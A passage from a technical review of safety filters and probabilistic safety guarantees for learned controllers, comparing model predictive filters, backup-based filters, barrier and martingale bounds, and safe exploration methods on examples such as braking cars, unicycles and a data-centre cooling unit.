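Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated mass on a spring with a damper. The position had to stay between −1 and 1, the speed between −0.4 and 1, and the force between −2.5 and 2.5. The model's parameters were wrong by 20%. In place of a learned controller, they used a signal made of two sine waves, chosen because it yields informative data. The mass started at the upper speed limit, and the first proposed force was zero. By their equations, this force would have raised the speed to 1.01, so the unfiltered system broke a limit at once. With a horizon of 20 steps, the filter kept the mass within its limits and changed the force only near the edge of the set of states with a valid plan.

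They computed $\Omega$ from 600 recorded transitions, and the matrices they print show how much room it takes up. The deviation can reach about 0.15 in position and 0.29 in speed. The plan may therefore use only 85% of the permitted range of positions and 59% of the range of speeds. The correction can need up to 1.4 of the 2.5 units of force, which leaves 1.1 for the plan itself. So more than half the force is held in reserve to cover a 20% error in the parameters. (The 600 transitions also make the guarantee a statistical one, since a disturbance worse than any recorded one remains possible.)

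The terminal set can grow while the system runs. If the planning problem is convex, as it is here, any state between two states with valid plans also has a valid plan. The filter can therefore add the states it has visited, and everything between them, to the terminal set. In a second run with a horizon of 10, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

### Longer plans without a terminal set

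Yang and colleagues show what happens when a controller plans further ahead instead of using a terminal set. In their emergency-braking task, the car should use as little braking effort as possible. Effort is the squared deceleration, so hard braking is penalized much more than gentle braking.

With a five-step plan and no terminal condition, the car crashes. Each plan covers only half a second and satisfies the limit for that long without hard braking, so the planner doesn't brake hard at first. When it plans again at the next step, the new plan requires harder braking than the previous one did. By the fifth plan the car is braking as hard as it can, but no action can prevent the collision.

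Yang and colleagues ran the planner from a grid of starting states and compared the region where a valid plan exists with the region from which the planner keeps finding valid plans indefinitely. With a short horizon, the first region is too large because it includes states from which the car cannot stop in time. The second is too small because the planner uses up its braking distance even when it starts from a state it could have handled. As the horizon grows, the first region shrinks and the second expands, and at ten steps both nearly match the set of states from which the car can stop in time.

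Ten steps are enough because full braking slows this car by 1 m/s per step, so it can stop from 10 m/s within the plan. A higher speed would need a longer plan, as it did for the earlier braking car. A designer who leaves out the terminal set therefore has to know how long the slowest recovery takes.

The same experiments cover planners that use a barrier condition, a safety index or a reachability function instead of a list of future limits. Here $k$ and $n$ are the parameters of the functions.

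| Condition in the planner | States with a valid plan | States from which the planner stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Limits over a short horizon | Too many | Too few |
| Limits over 10 steps | Nearly right | Nearly right |
| Barrier with $k = 0.5$ | Far too few | The same states |
| Barrier with $k = 0.05$ | The largest possible set | The same states |
| Safety index with $n = 2$, $k = 5$ | More than it can keep safe | Fewer |
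| Safety index with $n = 0.5$, $k = 0.23$ | The largest possible set | The same states |
| Reachability function | The largest possible set | The same states |

With the right parameters, the functions match the ten-step plan while using only a one-step prediction. The functions alone must then account for later steps, and somebody has to derive them beforehand.

For a trained policy, the region also depends on how long it has been trained. Under the ten-step limits, the policy was safe from only a few states after 10 training iterations. From some other states, it satisfied the limits for ten steps and crashed later, although a better policy could have stopped. After 10,000 iterations, its regions were close to the planner's.

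In a second task, a unicycle had to drive round a circular obstacle, and plans that were too short again led to collisions. A hand-designed barrier function kept the unicycle safe but rejected many harmless starting states, including some from which the unicycle avoided the obstacle anyway. A reachability function learned by a neural network accepted far more states than the barrier, nearly as many as a long plan. Such a network shifts computation from run time to training, but there is no proof that the region it accepts is invariant.

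### Checking one known manoeuvre

Searching over all plans takes a lot of computation. The backup-based filters that Kim and colleagues compare in their 2026 review avoid most of the search by fixing the backup manoeuvre in advance. Each filter simulates the manoeuvre and tests whether it stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set. The filters differ in when the manoeuvre would begin.

*Model predictive shielding* considers the trajectory in which the policy acts for one more update interval and the backup controller then takes over. The policy may act if this trajectory passes the test; otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately. The shifted-plan argument applies here too, since the rest of the last valid trajectory is always available.

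*gatekeeper* simulates many possible switching times and picks the latest one that passes. The policy may act if any switching time later than zero passes.

A *backup control barrier function* is built from the set of states in which the backup manoeuvre would succeed if it began immediately. This set is control invariant. The filter imposes a barrier condition at every point of the simulated manoeuvre. Of the actions that satisfy all these conditions, it applies the one closest to the policy's. Unlike the other two filters, it can apply a compromise between the policy's action and the backup controller's.

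Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action wherever shielding does, because the switching time that shielding tests is one of those gatekeeper tests. In the region where the backup barrier function leaves the policy's action unchanged, gatekeeper also accepts that action, except possibly at the region's edge.

Their first test shows the difference. A robot moves in the plane as a double integrator, with an acceleration of at most 0.5 m/s² in each direction, and must avoid a disc at the origin. The policy follows a line 2 m above the centre of the disc, and the backup controller steers to a line 2 m below it. If the robot is above and to the left of the disc, moving right at 2 m/s, switching immediately to the backup controller can take it through the disc. If it first follows the policy past the disc, it can then cross to the lower line safely.

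Shielding and the backup barrier function consider only an immediate or nearly immediate switch, so they reject many of these states. gatekeeper accepts them and keeps a visibly larger part of the viability kernel safe. Kim and colleagues plot these sets without giving areas, but they report figures for two other tests, each averaged over five runs. In the hallway test, the same kind of robot has to reach a goal in a corridor that a faster obstacle sweeps repeatedly, and the robot can hide in a side pocket. In the highway test, a detailed model of a car drives along a clear lane, and the backup manoeuvre is a change to an empty lane on the far side of an occupied one.

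| Test | Filter | Time during which the filter overrode the policy | Reached the goal | Average computation per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 71.2% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Shielding | 44.7% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 12.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Highway | Backup barrier function | 39.2% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Shielding | 32.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
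| Highway | gatekeeper | 0% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

In the hallway, shielding and the backup barrier function sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it avoided a collision but never reached its destination. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass, and left as soon as it had a way to retreat later.

Part of this result comes from the choice of backup manoeuvre. The highway backup changes across an occupied lane, which is an odd choice when the car's own lane is clear. Shielding would probably have interfered much less if the backup had been to brake in the lane. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three filters depend on the quality of the backup controller and the model.

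gatekeeper also relies more heavily on prediction. On average it approved 6 seconds of the policy's future behaviour in both tests, against less than 0.1 seconds for shielding, and during those seconds an immediate switch to the backup controller may be unsafe. The formulation includes no disturbances, and none of the policies in the tests was a learned one. With learned dynamics, the simulated trajectories would need a margin at every step, and a policy that is still learning would have to stay fixed for as long as the approved trajectory lasts. It would be interesting to see how much of gatekeeper's advantage is left after that.

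### Short plans with a barrier at the end

A barrier function can define a plan's terminal set. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (Dokania and Nakka, 2026) requires the planned states to avoid the obstacle at every step, but imposes the barrier condition $h \geq 0$ only on the last state. Earlier designs imposed a barrier condition along the plan as well.

Their example is a unicycle near a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m. It can brake at 1 m/s², and the barrier function is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

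$$h = \sqrt{x^2+y^2} - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

This is the car's barrier applied in every direction. It is valid but overcautious, because it requires the full stopping distance even when the unicycle is driving past the obstacle or away from it. Planning several steps ahead can make up for this by letting the unicycle drive on for a few steps and meet the barrier condition afterwards.

Dokania and Nakka tested 10,000 positions in a 5 m by 5 m square, at two combinations of speed and turning. The table gives the share of positions with a valid plan.

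| Steps in the plan | 1 m/s, straight: barrier throughout | 1 m/s, straight: barrier at the end | 1.5 m/s, turning: barrier throughout | 1.5 m/s, turning: barrier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4% | 74.0% | 44.4% | 48.2% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 79.8% | 44.4% | 61.0% |
| 11 | 72.4% | 83.0% | 44.4% | 72.5% |
| 16 | 72.4% | 83.9% | 44.4% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 72.4% | 84.2% | 44.4% | 79.7% |

When every state in a plan must satisfy the barrier condition, planning further ahead does not add valid starting states. Satisfying the condition at the next state ensures that it can be satisfied at all later ones, so a plan of any length exists whenever a one-step plan does. When only the final state must satisfy the condition, adding steps can enlarge the set of valid starting states and never shrinks it, because the planner can always append an action that keeps the system in the terminal set.

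Dokania and Nakka report that the number of positions without a plan fell by factors of 1.7 and 2.7. These factors understate the improvement, because about an eighth of the positions are inside the obstacle, where no method could find a plan. If we leave those out of the count, the positions without a plan fall from about 15% to 3% of all positions in the first case and from 43% to 8% in the second. Some of the remaining positions have no possible plan either, because the unicycle is too close to the obstacle and moving too fast to avoid it.

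The unicycle also had to circle the obstacle at 0.69 m/s, only 10 cm from its edge. On this path $h$ is about −0.14, so a controller that must keep $h \geq 0$ throughout cannot follow it. In the simulations, such a controller stayed too far out or drove too slowly, while the controller with the barrier at the end of its plan followed the circle.

An appendix compares the method with a stricter planner that imposes the barrier on the last two steps. Its example is meant to show that the stricter planner can reject a safe two-step plan. The printed plan exceeds the example's speed limit, because the first action of 1.5 brings the speed to 0.8 and the limit is 0.75. With a first action of 1.45, the plan is safe and the stricter planner still rejects it.

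All this assumes an exact model and no disturbances. With a learned model, the controller would need the tubes or ellipsoids from the 2018 papers around every planned state. Those sets grow along the plan, so a longer plan would help only if its gains outweighed that growth.

### How errors grow along a plan

Suppose a model's prediction is off by at most 0.05 per step, and the system is unstable, so any existing deviation grows by 20% per step. The actual state can then differ from the predicted one by up to 0.05 after one step, 0.37 after five, 1.3 after ten and 9.3 after twenty. If the safety limit is 1 away from the predicted path, a ten-step plan cannot guarantee that the system stays within it, even though the one-step prediction is accurate.

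Feedback is the main way to limit deviations from the plan. If a correction like that of Wabersich and Zeilinger shrinks deviations by 20% per step, the total deviation never exceeds 0.25, however long the plan is, but the controller must keep some force in reserve for the correction.

Koller and colleagues also plan with feedback, but their ellipsoids can still grow quickly because the margin added at each step increases with the ellipsoid's size. The margin has three parts: the uncertainty of the Gaussian process at the centre of the ellipsoid, a term proportional to the ellipsoid's size, and a term proportional to the square of its size, which covers the curvature of the known part of the model.

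Koller and colleagues measured the effect of the planning horizon on a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright. The controller started with 25 observations from inside the terminal set and then looked for informative new ones, always keeping a plan that led back to the set. With a horizon of one step, it could never go further than one step outside the terminal set, and it soon had little left to learn. Four steps gave the best results. With five, the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was often too large to fit into the terminal set, and the controller became too cautious. Longer horizons were worse at the beginning but caught up once the model had improved, so they suggest lengthening the horizon as data accumulate.

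Four steps is a short horizon, and the conditions were favourable. The experiment used a fixed caution factor $\beta$ of 2 instead of the value the theorem requires, and a terminal set derived from the true dynamics, which a controller on a real machine would not know. With the theoretical $\beta$, the ellipsoids would have been larger wherever that value exceeds 2, and the best horizon might have been even shorter.

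### Computation and lost performance

For the unicycle, which has five state variables and two action variables, a 40-step plan in Dokania and Nakka's formulation has 280 unknowns, which the solver must find again every 0.05 s. Because the dynamics are nonlinear, the solver may also stop without an answer. The proof of recursive feasibility shows that the shifted plan is a valid first guess. Dokania and Nakka say that starting from it speeds up the computation significantly, but they don't give times.

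The backup-based filters were fast enough in simulation. Kim and colleagues updated them every 100 ms in the hallway and every 50 ms on the highway, and the slowest filter took 28 ms on average. Because gatekeeper tries the latest switching time first and stops at the first success, it is quick on a clear road and slow in the hallway. When they tested all switching times in parallel, its average time in the hallway fell from 10.86 to 1.30 ms with the same behaviour. If a controller has a deadline, however, its designer needs to know the longest time, not just the average, or at least provide a stored plan for the updates it misses.

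Performance suffers whenever a filter overrides a policy that would have been safe, and the robot that never left its pocket is the extreme case. Performance can also suffer when the filter is right to intervene. Koller and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that an RL policy detached from its filter may keep steering towards a limit while the filter keeps pushing it back, so that the system oscillates there. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest giving the learner information about where the limit is, for example through a barrier function as an additional input.

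Koller and colleagues instead have the planner do both tasks. It computes a safety plan, which must lead back to the terminal set, and a performance plan, which aims for the goal using a simpler, less cautious prediction. The two plans must share their first action but may differ afterwards. For a car approaching a bend, the performance plan can cover the whole bend, while the safety plan only has to return the car to the middle of the lane at low speed. In the pendulum experiments, adding a five-step performance plan increased the information gained at every safety horizon except the one-step horizon.

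## How does a small risk at each step add up?

The proofs for barrier filters and planners require every step to keep the system in a control invariant set. If the noise or the model's error has only a probabilistic bound, each step has a small chance of failing. If this chance is at most $p$ from every state in the set, the system stays in the set for $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-p)^T$. With the cooling unit's 30-second steps, this gives the following guarantees.

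| Steps | Time | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.000017$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 minutes | 98% | 99.97% |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 37% | 98% |
| 2,880 | 1 day | 6% | 95% |

A controller that is 99.9% safe at each step has almost no guarantee of staying safe over a day of 2,880 steps. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For 95% safety over a day, the designer can therefore divide the permitted 5% risk equally among the steps, which gives a smaller $p$ of about 0.000017 for each.

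The two calculations hold under different conditions. Multiplication requires the chance of failing to be at most $p$ from every state in the set and after every history that has stayed in it, though the steps need not be independent. An average risk of 0.001 is not enough. Suppose a pump shuts down for one step in every 1,000, at a time the controller cannot predict, and the room overheats whenever it does. Each step has a risk of 0.001, but the probability of getting through 1,000 steps is zero, not the 37% that multiplication gives. The union bound requires only the overall risk of each step, and here it correctly gives a lower bound of zero on that probability.

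Both results are lower bounds, so the 6% means that the room overheats on at most 94% of days. The actual share may be lower, because the risk at a step may be far below $p$ when the room is well within its limit. Lu and colleagues divide the permitted risk equally among $T$ steps. They add that the union bound can be quite conservative because successive states depend on each other. If the room is too hot at one step, it is probably too hot at the next, but the union bound adds the risks of both steps in full.

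If the noise is normally distributed, a margin about a third larger makes the risk per step much smaller. Reducing the risk from 0.001 to 0.000017 raises the necessary margin from 3.1 to 4.1 standard deviations, or from 0.31 to 0.41 °C in the invented room. It is harder to know whether the noise is still normal that far from the mean. To confirm a risk of 0.000017 with 95% confidence from independent steps alone, an engineer would have to observe about 172,800 steps without a violation, which takes 60 days.

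### A low risk of leaving the wrong set

Neither calculation helps if $p$ is the risk of leaving a constraint set that is not invariant. For example, the car that is 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s will hit it even under full braking, but its risk of doing so is zero at each of the first 20 steps and one at the next. A controller that combined the risks so far would report 100% safety throughout those 20 steps.

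Without an invariant set, the designer can't assume that the risk is at most $p$ from every state the system can reach. The designer instead has to work out, from the start, the risk at each future step under a given policy.

In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) certify safety one step ahead from recorded transitions alone, without a model of the dynamics. They show, with a stated confidence, that from at least a fraction $1-\alpha_1$ of the constraint set, the next state is also in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$. They propose applying this result again at every step, but acknowledge that it does not guarantee the safety of every trajectory.

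However, the fraction measures volume, and a controller does not visit all parts of the set equally often. If the permitted temperatures run from 20 to 27 °C and 1% of them are uncertified, the uncertified part could be the top 0.07 °C. A controller that saves electricity by running close to the limit might spend most of its time in that range.

### Fresh noise and a wrong model

Noise is new at every step, so its risk accumulates. Error in the learned model behaves differently, because the model is either close enough to the truth or it is not. If the true model is in the ball of Lu and colleagues, which has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, every check that covers the whole ball is valid, however many checks the controller makes. The designer therefore pays $\alpha$ once, and the total risk over $T$ steps is at most

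$$\alpha + Tp.$$

For 95% safety over a day, the designer could allow a 2% risk from model error and a 3% risk from noise, which leaves a noise risk of about 0.00001 per step. The model's confidence should be counted once for the whole run, not multiplied over the steps. With 95% confidence in the model and no noise, a 20-step guarantee holds with 95% probability, whereas multiplying would give 36%.

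This holds only for a single estimate, or for a bound that covers all later estimates together. A controller that fits a new model and computes a new 95% ball every day has up to a 5% chance of error each day. Over 30 days, the union bound adds these chances up to 150%. Wu, Wagner and colleagues criticise an earlier data-driven method for reusing one confidence level across several stages. They suggest dividing the permitted error among the stages or using *confidence sequences*, which are bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Both options widen the margin at any given time.

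Counting the risk of model error only once has a drawback too. If the true model lies outside the ball, the same error can recur at every step and in every machine that uses the model. For example, 1,000 cooling units that share a model could fail together, while failures from independent noise would be scattered.

Lu and colleagues point out that noise also makes a violation more likely the more times a controller repeats a safe sequence of actions from the same starting state. A ten-minute sequence that is safe with 99% probability has only a 24% chance of staying safe through 144 independent runs, or one day of operation. They also prove that the variance of the state stays bounded in a stable linear system. This keeps the risk at each step from growing indefinitely, but the total risk still rises with every step.

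### Why unbounded noise rules out certainty

If the noise is normally distributed, even the safest action carries some risk. Suppose the invented room must stay between 26 and 27 °C, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 °C. From anywhere in this range, the controller's safest choice is to aim for 26.5 °C at the next step. The room then leaves the range only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.0000006. Since this risk is the same at every step, multiplying the probabilities of staying in range at each step gives the exact probability of staying in range throughout. The room has a 99.8% chance of staying in range for a day and a 55% chance for a year, and it will certainly leave the range eventually.

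Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, argue that barrier methods for deterministic systems do not carry over to such noise because keeping the state in a set with high probability at every instant still lets the remaining risk accumulate. How much this matters in practice depends on how wide the set is compared with the noise. With a range of 7 °C instead of 1 °C, the best controller's risk per step would be too small to matter. Lu and colleagues note that real noise is typically small and bounded, so very rare violations are partly a consequence of modelling the noise as normally distributed.

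When the noise is bounded, lasting safety can again be certain. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider a closed and bounded constraint set, continuous dynamics under a fixed policy, and independent disturbances that can come arbitrarily close to any point of a known bounded set. They prove that the system has a positive probability of staying within its limits for ever, from at least one starting state, if and only if the constraint set contains an invariant set, which no possible disturbance can make the system leave. Without an invariant set, the probability of lasting safety is zero from every starting state.

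Their method uses this result to stop the risk from accumulating. It first computes an invariant set from the dynamics and the bounds on the disturbance. It then uses sampled disturbances to certify that the system will probably reach this set within a fixed number of steps without a violation. There is no further risk once the system is in the set, so the method can certify safety for all time from finitely many samples. However, it needs the exact dynamics and a correct bound on the disturbance, and a learned model provides neither by itself.

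### Martingale bounds

Adding up equal risks is wasteful if the system moves away from its limit. A different group of bounds follows a single quantity $W$ that measures danger. If $W$ is never negative and its expected next value never exceeds its present value, $W$ is a *nonnegative supermartingale*. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, then states that

$$\Pr(W_t \text{ ever reaches } \lambda) \leq \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

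The inequality covers all future time, although its condition concerns only one step.

For example, suppose the invented room starts at 26.8 °C, has only the upper limit of 27 °C, and its controller always removes 0.6 °C. The average temperature then falls by 0.1 °C per step. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 °C, the expected next value of $W_t = e^{20(x_t-27)}$ equals its present value. $W_t$ starts at $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ and exceeds 1 if the room overheats, so the probability of ever overheating is at most 1.8%. The first step alone has a risk of 0.13%, and treating every step as equally risky would have guaranteed only a 2% chance of staying within the limit for a day.

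In this simple case we can also compute the risk at each later step exactly. These risks shrink quickly, and their sum is about 0.9%, half of Ville's bound. That calculation is impractical for most nonlinear systems, but checking the condition on $W$ takes only a one-step expectation. Because the noise is unbounded, the guarantee for all time depends on the room getting colder indefinitely. With a realistic controller the temperature would eventually level off, and the risk would then start to accumulate again.

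Barrier functions provide a more general way to construct $W$. Suppose $h$ is negative outside the constraint set and never larger than $B$, and that the controller satisfies the barrier condition in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x_{t+1})] \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t).$$

For a horizon of $T$ steps, $W_t = B - (1-\gamma)^{T-t}h(x_t)$ is then a nonnegative supermartingale until the first violation, when it exceeds $B$. Ville's inequality gives

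$$\Pr(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \leq 1 - (1-\gamma)^T\,\frac{h(x_0)}{B}.$$

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a rescaling of this kind. The fraction $h(x_0)/B$ measures how far inside the set the system starts. With $\gamma = 0.001$ and a fraction of 0.95, the bound on the risk is 7% after 20 steps, 65% after 1,000 and 95% after a day. With $\gamma = 0$ the bound would stay at 5% forever, but no controller can satisfy the $\gamma = 0$ condition throughout a bounded set if the noise is unbounded, because the system is certain to leave the set eventually.

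*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) notes that Ville's inequality only applies to barrier functions with an upper limit, and instead uses Freedman's inequality, which uses limits on the size and variance of each random change. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) derives martingale conditions for systems with normally distributed noise. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses functions that change over time, which give tighter bounds on the probability of reaching a target safely than one fixed function does.

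### A barrier for the probability of safety

Wang and colleagues avoid such approximations by working directly with the safety probability. Let $\Psi(x)$ be the probability that the system, starting from $x$ under a given *reference controller*, stays in the constraint set throughout a window of time, such as ten minutes. They call their technique *probabilistic invariance* because it keeps $\Psi(x)$ above a threshold $1-\delta$, whereas an ordinary barrier keeps the state inside a set.

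Their original condition is for continuous time. In discrete time, with one step as the unit, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi(x_{t+1})] - (1-\delta) \;\geq\; (1-a)\,\big(\Psi(x_t) - (1-\delta)\big), \qquad 0 \leq a \leq 1.$$

This is the barrier condition in expectation, with $\Psi(x) - (1-\delta)$ as the barrier function. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and $a = 0.5$. If $\Psi$ is 0.96, the action may reduce its expected value to as low as 0.93. If $\Psi$ is 0.86, the action must raise its expected value to at least 0.88.

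If the system starts above the threshold and the controller satisfies the condition at every step, the average of $\Psi(x_t)$ over all possible runs never falls below $1-\delta$. The proof averages both sides of the condition at each step, so runs with a high $\Psi$ can offset a run with a low one. The controller evaluates only the next step, but $\Psi$ already accounts for the rest of the window, including any states with no safe action.

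The guarantee applies to each window separately, so even with a threshold of 0.90, the chance of ever leaving the constraint set can exceed 10%. If $\Psi$ refers to the reference controller, it describes what would happen if that controller ran for the whole window, not what the filtered controller will do.

The condition must also be achievable. After an irreversible crash, no action can raise $\Psi$ above zero. If such a crash is certain eventually, the controller cannot satisfy the condition forever. A guarantee for every later window therefore makes most sense for systems that can recover from a violation, as a room can from overheating. If the window instead shrinks towards a fixed end time and $a = 0$, the reference controller's own action always satisfies the condition, because having fewer steps left cannot make the remaining run less safe on average.

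### What the controller must know beforehand

The controller needs $\Psi$ for every state it might reach. In continuous time, it also needs the gradient and second derivatives of $\Psi$. With these, the filter solves the same simple kind of problem as an ordinary continuous-time barrier filter. The long calculation happens offline and requires a model of the dynamics and the noise.

The direct way to estimate $\Psi$ is to simulate many runs from each state and count the safe ones. With 10,000 runs and a true value of 0.90, the typical error is 0.003. This is accurate enough for $\Psi$ but not for its slope, because the errors in the estimates at two states 0.01 apart produce a typical error of about 0.4 in the slope. Wang and colleagues therefore derive a differential equation that $\Psi$ must satisfy, of the type that describes how a substance drifts and spreads in a fluid. Its solution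 is smooth, so it can correct noisy estimates or replace some of the simulations.

*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, a later paper from the same group, adds two methods. One estimates $\Psi$ for a controller by reweighting runs recorded under a different controller. The other approximates the safety probability under the best possible controller, working backwards from the end of the window. Both methods still have to cover the relevant states in advance, which gets harder as the number of state variables grows.

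### Simulations with a trap

The later paper compares the method with three filters that constrain the ordinary barrier function $x - 1$. The state is a single number that starts at 3, is subject to strong normal noise, and must stay at or above 1. Each controller acts every 0.1 time units and always takes the riskiest action its condition permits. The new method uses a window of 10 time units and a threshold of 0.90. In a second system, the controller has no influence once the state falls to 1.5, and the state then drifts towards the limit. The table gives the expected probability of safety over the window.

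| Method | What it constrains at each step | First system | System with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic invariance | Long-run probability of safety | About 0.9 | About 0.8 |
| Conditional value at risk | Average of the worst outcomes | Lower | 0 |
| Probabilistic barrier certificate | 90% probability of meeting the barrier condition | Lower still | 0 |
| Stochastic barrier function | Average change of the barrier | Lowest | 0 |

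The first result illustrates how risk accumulates, but the two methods were allowed different amounts of risk. The probabilistic barrier certificate may fail its condition with 10% probability at each step, while the new method is allowed 10% over a window of 100 steps. By the union bound, an allowance of 0.1% per step would keep the certificate's risk over 100 steps to at most 10%.

The trap is a stronger reason to look ahead. States between 1 and 1.5 satisfy the limit, but the controller has no effect there, and the barrier $x - 1$ does not account for this. A barrier placed above 1.5 would at least have made the other filters react before the state entered the trap. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that a non-invariant constraint set is dangerous than that probabilistic invariance is better than a well-chosen barrier.

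The reported 0.8 is also below the threshold of at least 0.90 that the theorem guarantees if its assumptions hold. A likely reason is that no action can satisfy the condition inside the trap. In the first system, the stated reference controller pushes the state below the limit, so $\Psi$ under that controller would start well below 0.90, but the theorem requires it to start above 0.90. The simulations may have used another reference controller, but the paper does not describe one.

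In a small RL example, states range from 0 to 10, higher states are rewarded, and the limit is 5. The filter forces a step down whenever the state is above 5 and otherwise lets the policy choose the action. The learned policy stays mostly in the permitted region, but the filter acts only after a violation. From 5, an upward action and an upward disturbance can take the system to 7 in one step.

### Unknown parameters and hidden variables

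All of this assumes that the designer can compute $\Psi$ correctly, which is doubtful when the dynamics are learned from data. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the dynamics depend on an unknown parameter, such as road friction. A Bayesian estimator maintains a probability distribution over the parameter's value, and $\Psi$ averages over this distribution. The one-step condition also accounts for how the estimate will change after the next measurement. A language model turns the user's instructions into a constraint set and estimator settings. It runs too slowly to choose individual actions, but the method does not require it to do so.

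The method reportedly achieved a better balance of safety and performance in simulated lane keeping with low and uncertain friction. The condition applies only to the current step, so a planner can use a short horizon while $\Psi$ covers a longer one. However, the guarantee holds on average over the estimator's beliefs. If the estimator assigns a high probability to a dry road when the road is icy, $\Psi$ can stay above its threshold while the car is in danger.

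*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) extends the approach to systems with variables the controller cannot observe. Its condition is that the expected probability of staying safe until a fixed end time does not fall from one step to the next. This is the version with $a = 0$ and a shrinking window.

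## How do the guarantees differ between exploration and execution?

A safety certificate computed from a learned model depends on the model's accuracy, which is lowest when training begins. During exploration, the controller must still act to collect data, and at least some of its actions must have uncertain effects, because actions whose effects the model already predicts well add little information. A proof about one policy also does not cover the next one training produces. During execution, the controller can keep to actions it has tried many times.

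The one-step check for a Gaussian process, $\mu + \beta\sigma \leq s$, illustrates how safety restricts learning. It accepts an action only if

$$\sigma \leq \frac{s-\mu}{\beta}.$$

With a limit of 1 and $\beta = 3$, an action with a predicted next value of 0.94 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.02. If the predicted value is 0.7, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.1. A controller that explores safely can therefore take very uncertain actions only when they are predicted to end far inside the limits. It learns more slowly about states near the limit, although a data centre saves the most electricity by running there.

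*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes guarantee safety only after convergence. Designers can train the policy in a simulator, but simulators are never exact, and a policy that keeps learning on the real machine can violate the safety limits there.

Safety throughout training requires some prior knowledge, because without it nobody could certify even the first action. Lu and colleagues start from one action known to be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) starts from a control invariant set, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy. The table compares what these methods need and what they guarantee during learning.

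| Method | Known beforehand | Guarantee during learning | Resets between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A nominal safe action | Limits hold in expectation over a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Prajapat and colleagues | A control invariant set with a controller for it | Limits hold in every state, for all time, with high probability | No |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | At least one policy that is safe under every model considered possible | Expected total cost stays within a budget in every episode, with high probability | Yes |
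| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy that is safe under every model considered possible | Expected total cost stays within a budget in every episode, with high probability | Yes |

### A ball of safe actions for a cooling unit

Lu and colleagues do not filter individual actions. They compute a set of actions such that any sequence of $T$ actions from the set keeps the system safe in expectation. The controller can then choose at random from the set for $T$ steps without further checks, and random actions provide good data for estimating the matrices $A$ and $B$. The set is a ball of radius $\delta$ around a safe action $u^*$:

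$$B_\delta(u^*) = \{z : \lVert z - u^* \rVert \leq \delta\}.$$

To test a ball, the algorithm looks for the worst case. For every step $\tau$ up to $T$, it searches for matrices within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate, and actions $z_t$ within the ball, that together make the expected value of the limited variable as large as possible:

$$\max_{A,\,B,\,z_0,\dots,z_{\tau-1}} \Big[A^\tau x_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} A^{\tau-1-t} B z_t\Big]_\ell,$$

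where $\ell$ picks out the limited variable. If the result exceeds the limit at any step, the ball is too large. The algorithm doubles $\delta$ until a ball fails and then narrows down the largest radius that passes.

In the one-step test, a formula gives the worst case exactly. For several steps, Lu and colleagues derive an upper bound, but it is so loose that they use a numerical search instead. The search starts from random values and improves $A$, $B$ and the actions in turn, so it can stop before it reaches the true maximum. A ball that fails is unsafe under a plausible model that the search found, but a ball that passes may still be unsafe because the search may have missed the worst case.

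They tested the method on their model of the Google cooling unit, a fancoil that blows air over water-cooled coils. The model uses 30-second steps and includes interactions with nearby fancoils, and the test used a 20-step horizon. The nominal action, based on expert knowledge, was a fan speed of 1.833 and a water flow of 1.857 in normalised units.

In the first experiment, the algorithm received the true matrices as its estimate, and only the assumed error $\varepsilon$ varied. The safe radius was largest at $\varepsilon = 0$ and fell most steeply for small errors. At $\varepsilon = 0.0425$, which is 2.15% of the size of the true matrices, the radius was 0.2375. With any larger error, only the nominal action was left. (Lu and colleagues do not explain the jump from 0.2375 to zero.)

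A one-variable system helps to explain why an error of about 2% matters so much. Suppose $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$. Starting from zero, a constant action of 1 raises $x$ to 8.8 after 20 steps, because the effects of earlier actions add up. If the true coefficient is 0.9425 instead of 0.9, the same action raises $x$ to 12.1, or 37% more. The error doesn't affect the first step, because $x$ starts at zero.

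### Learning faster with several balls

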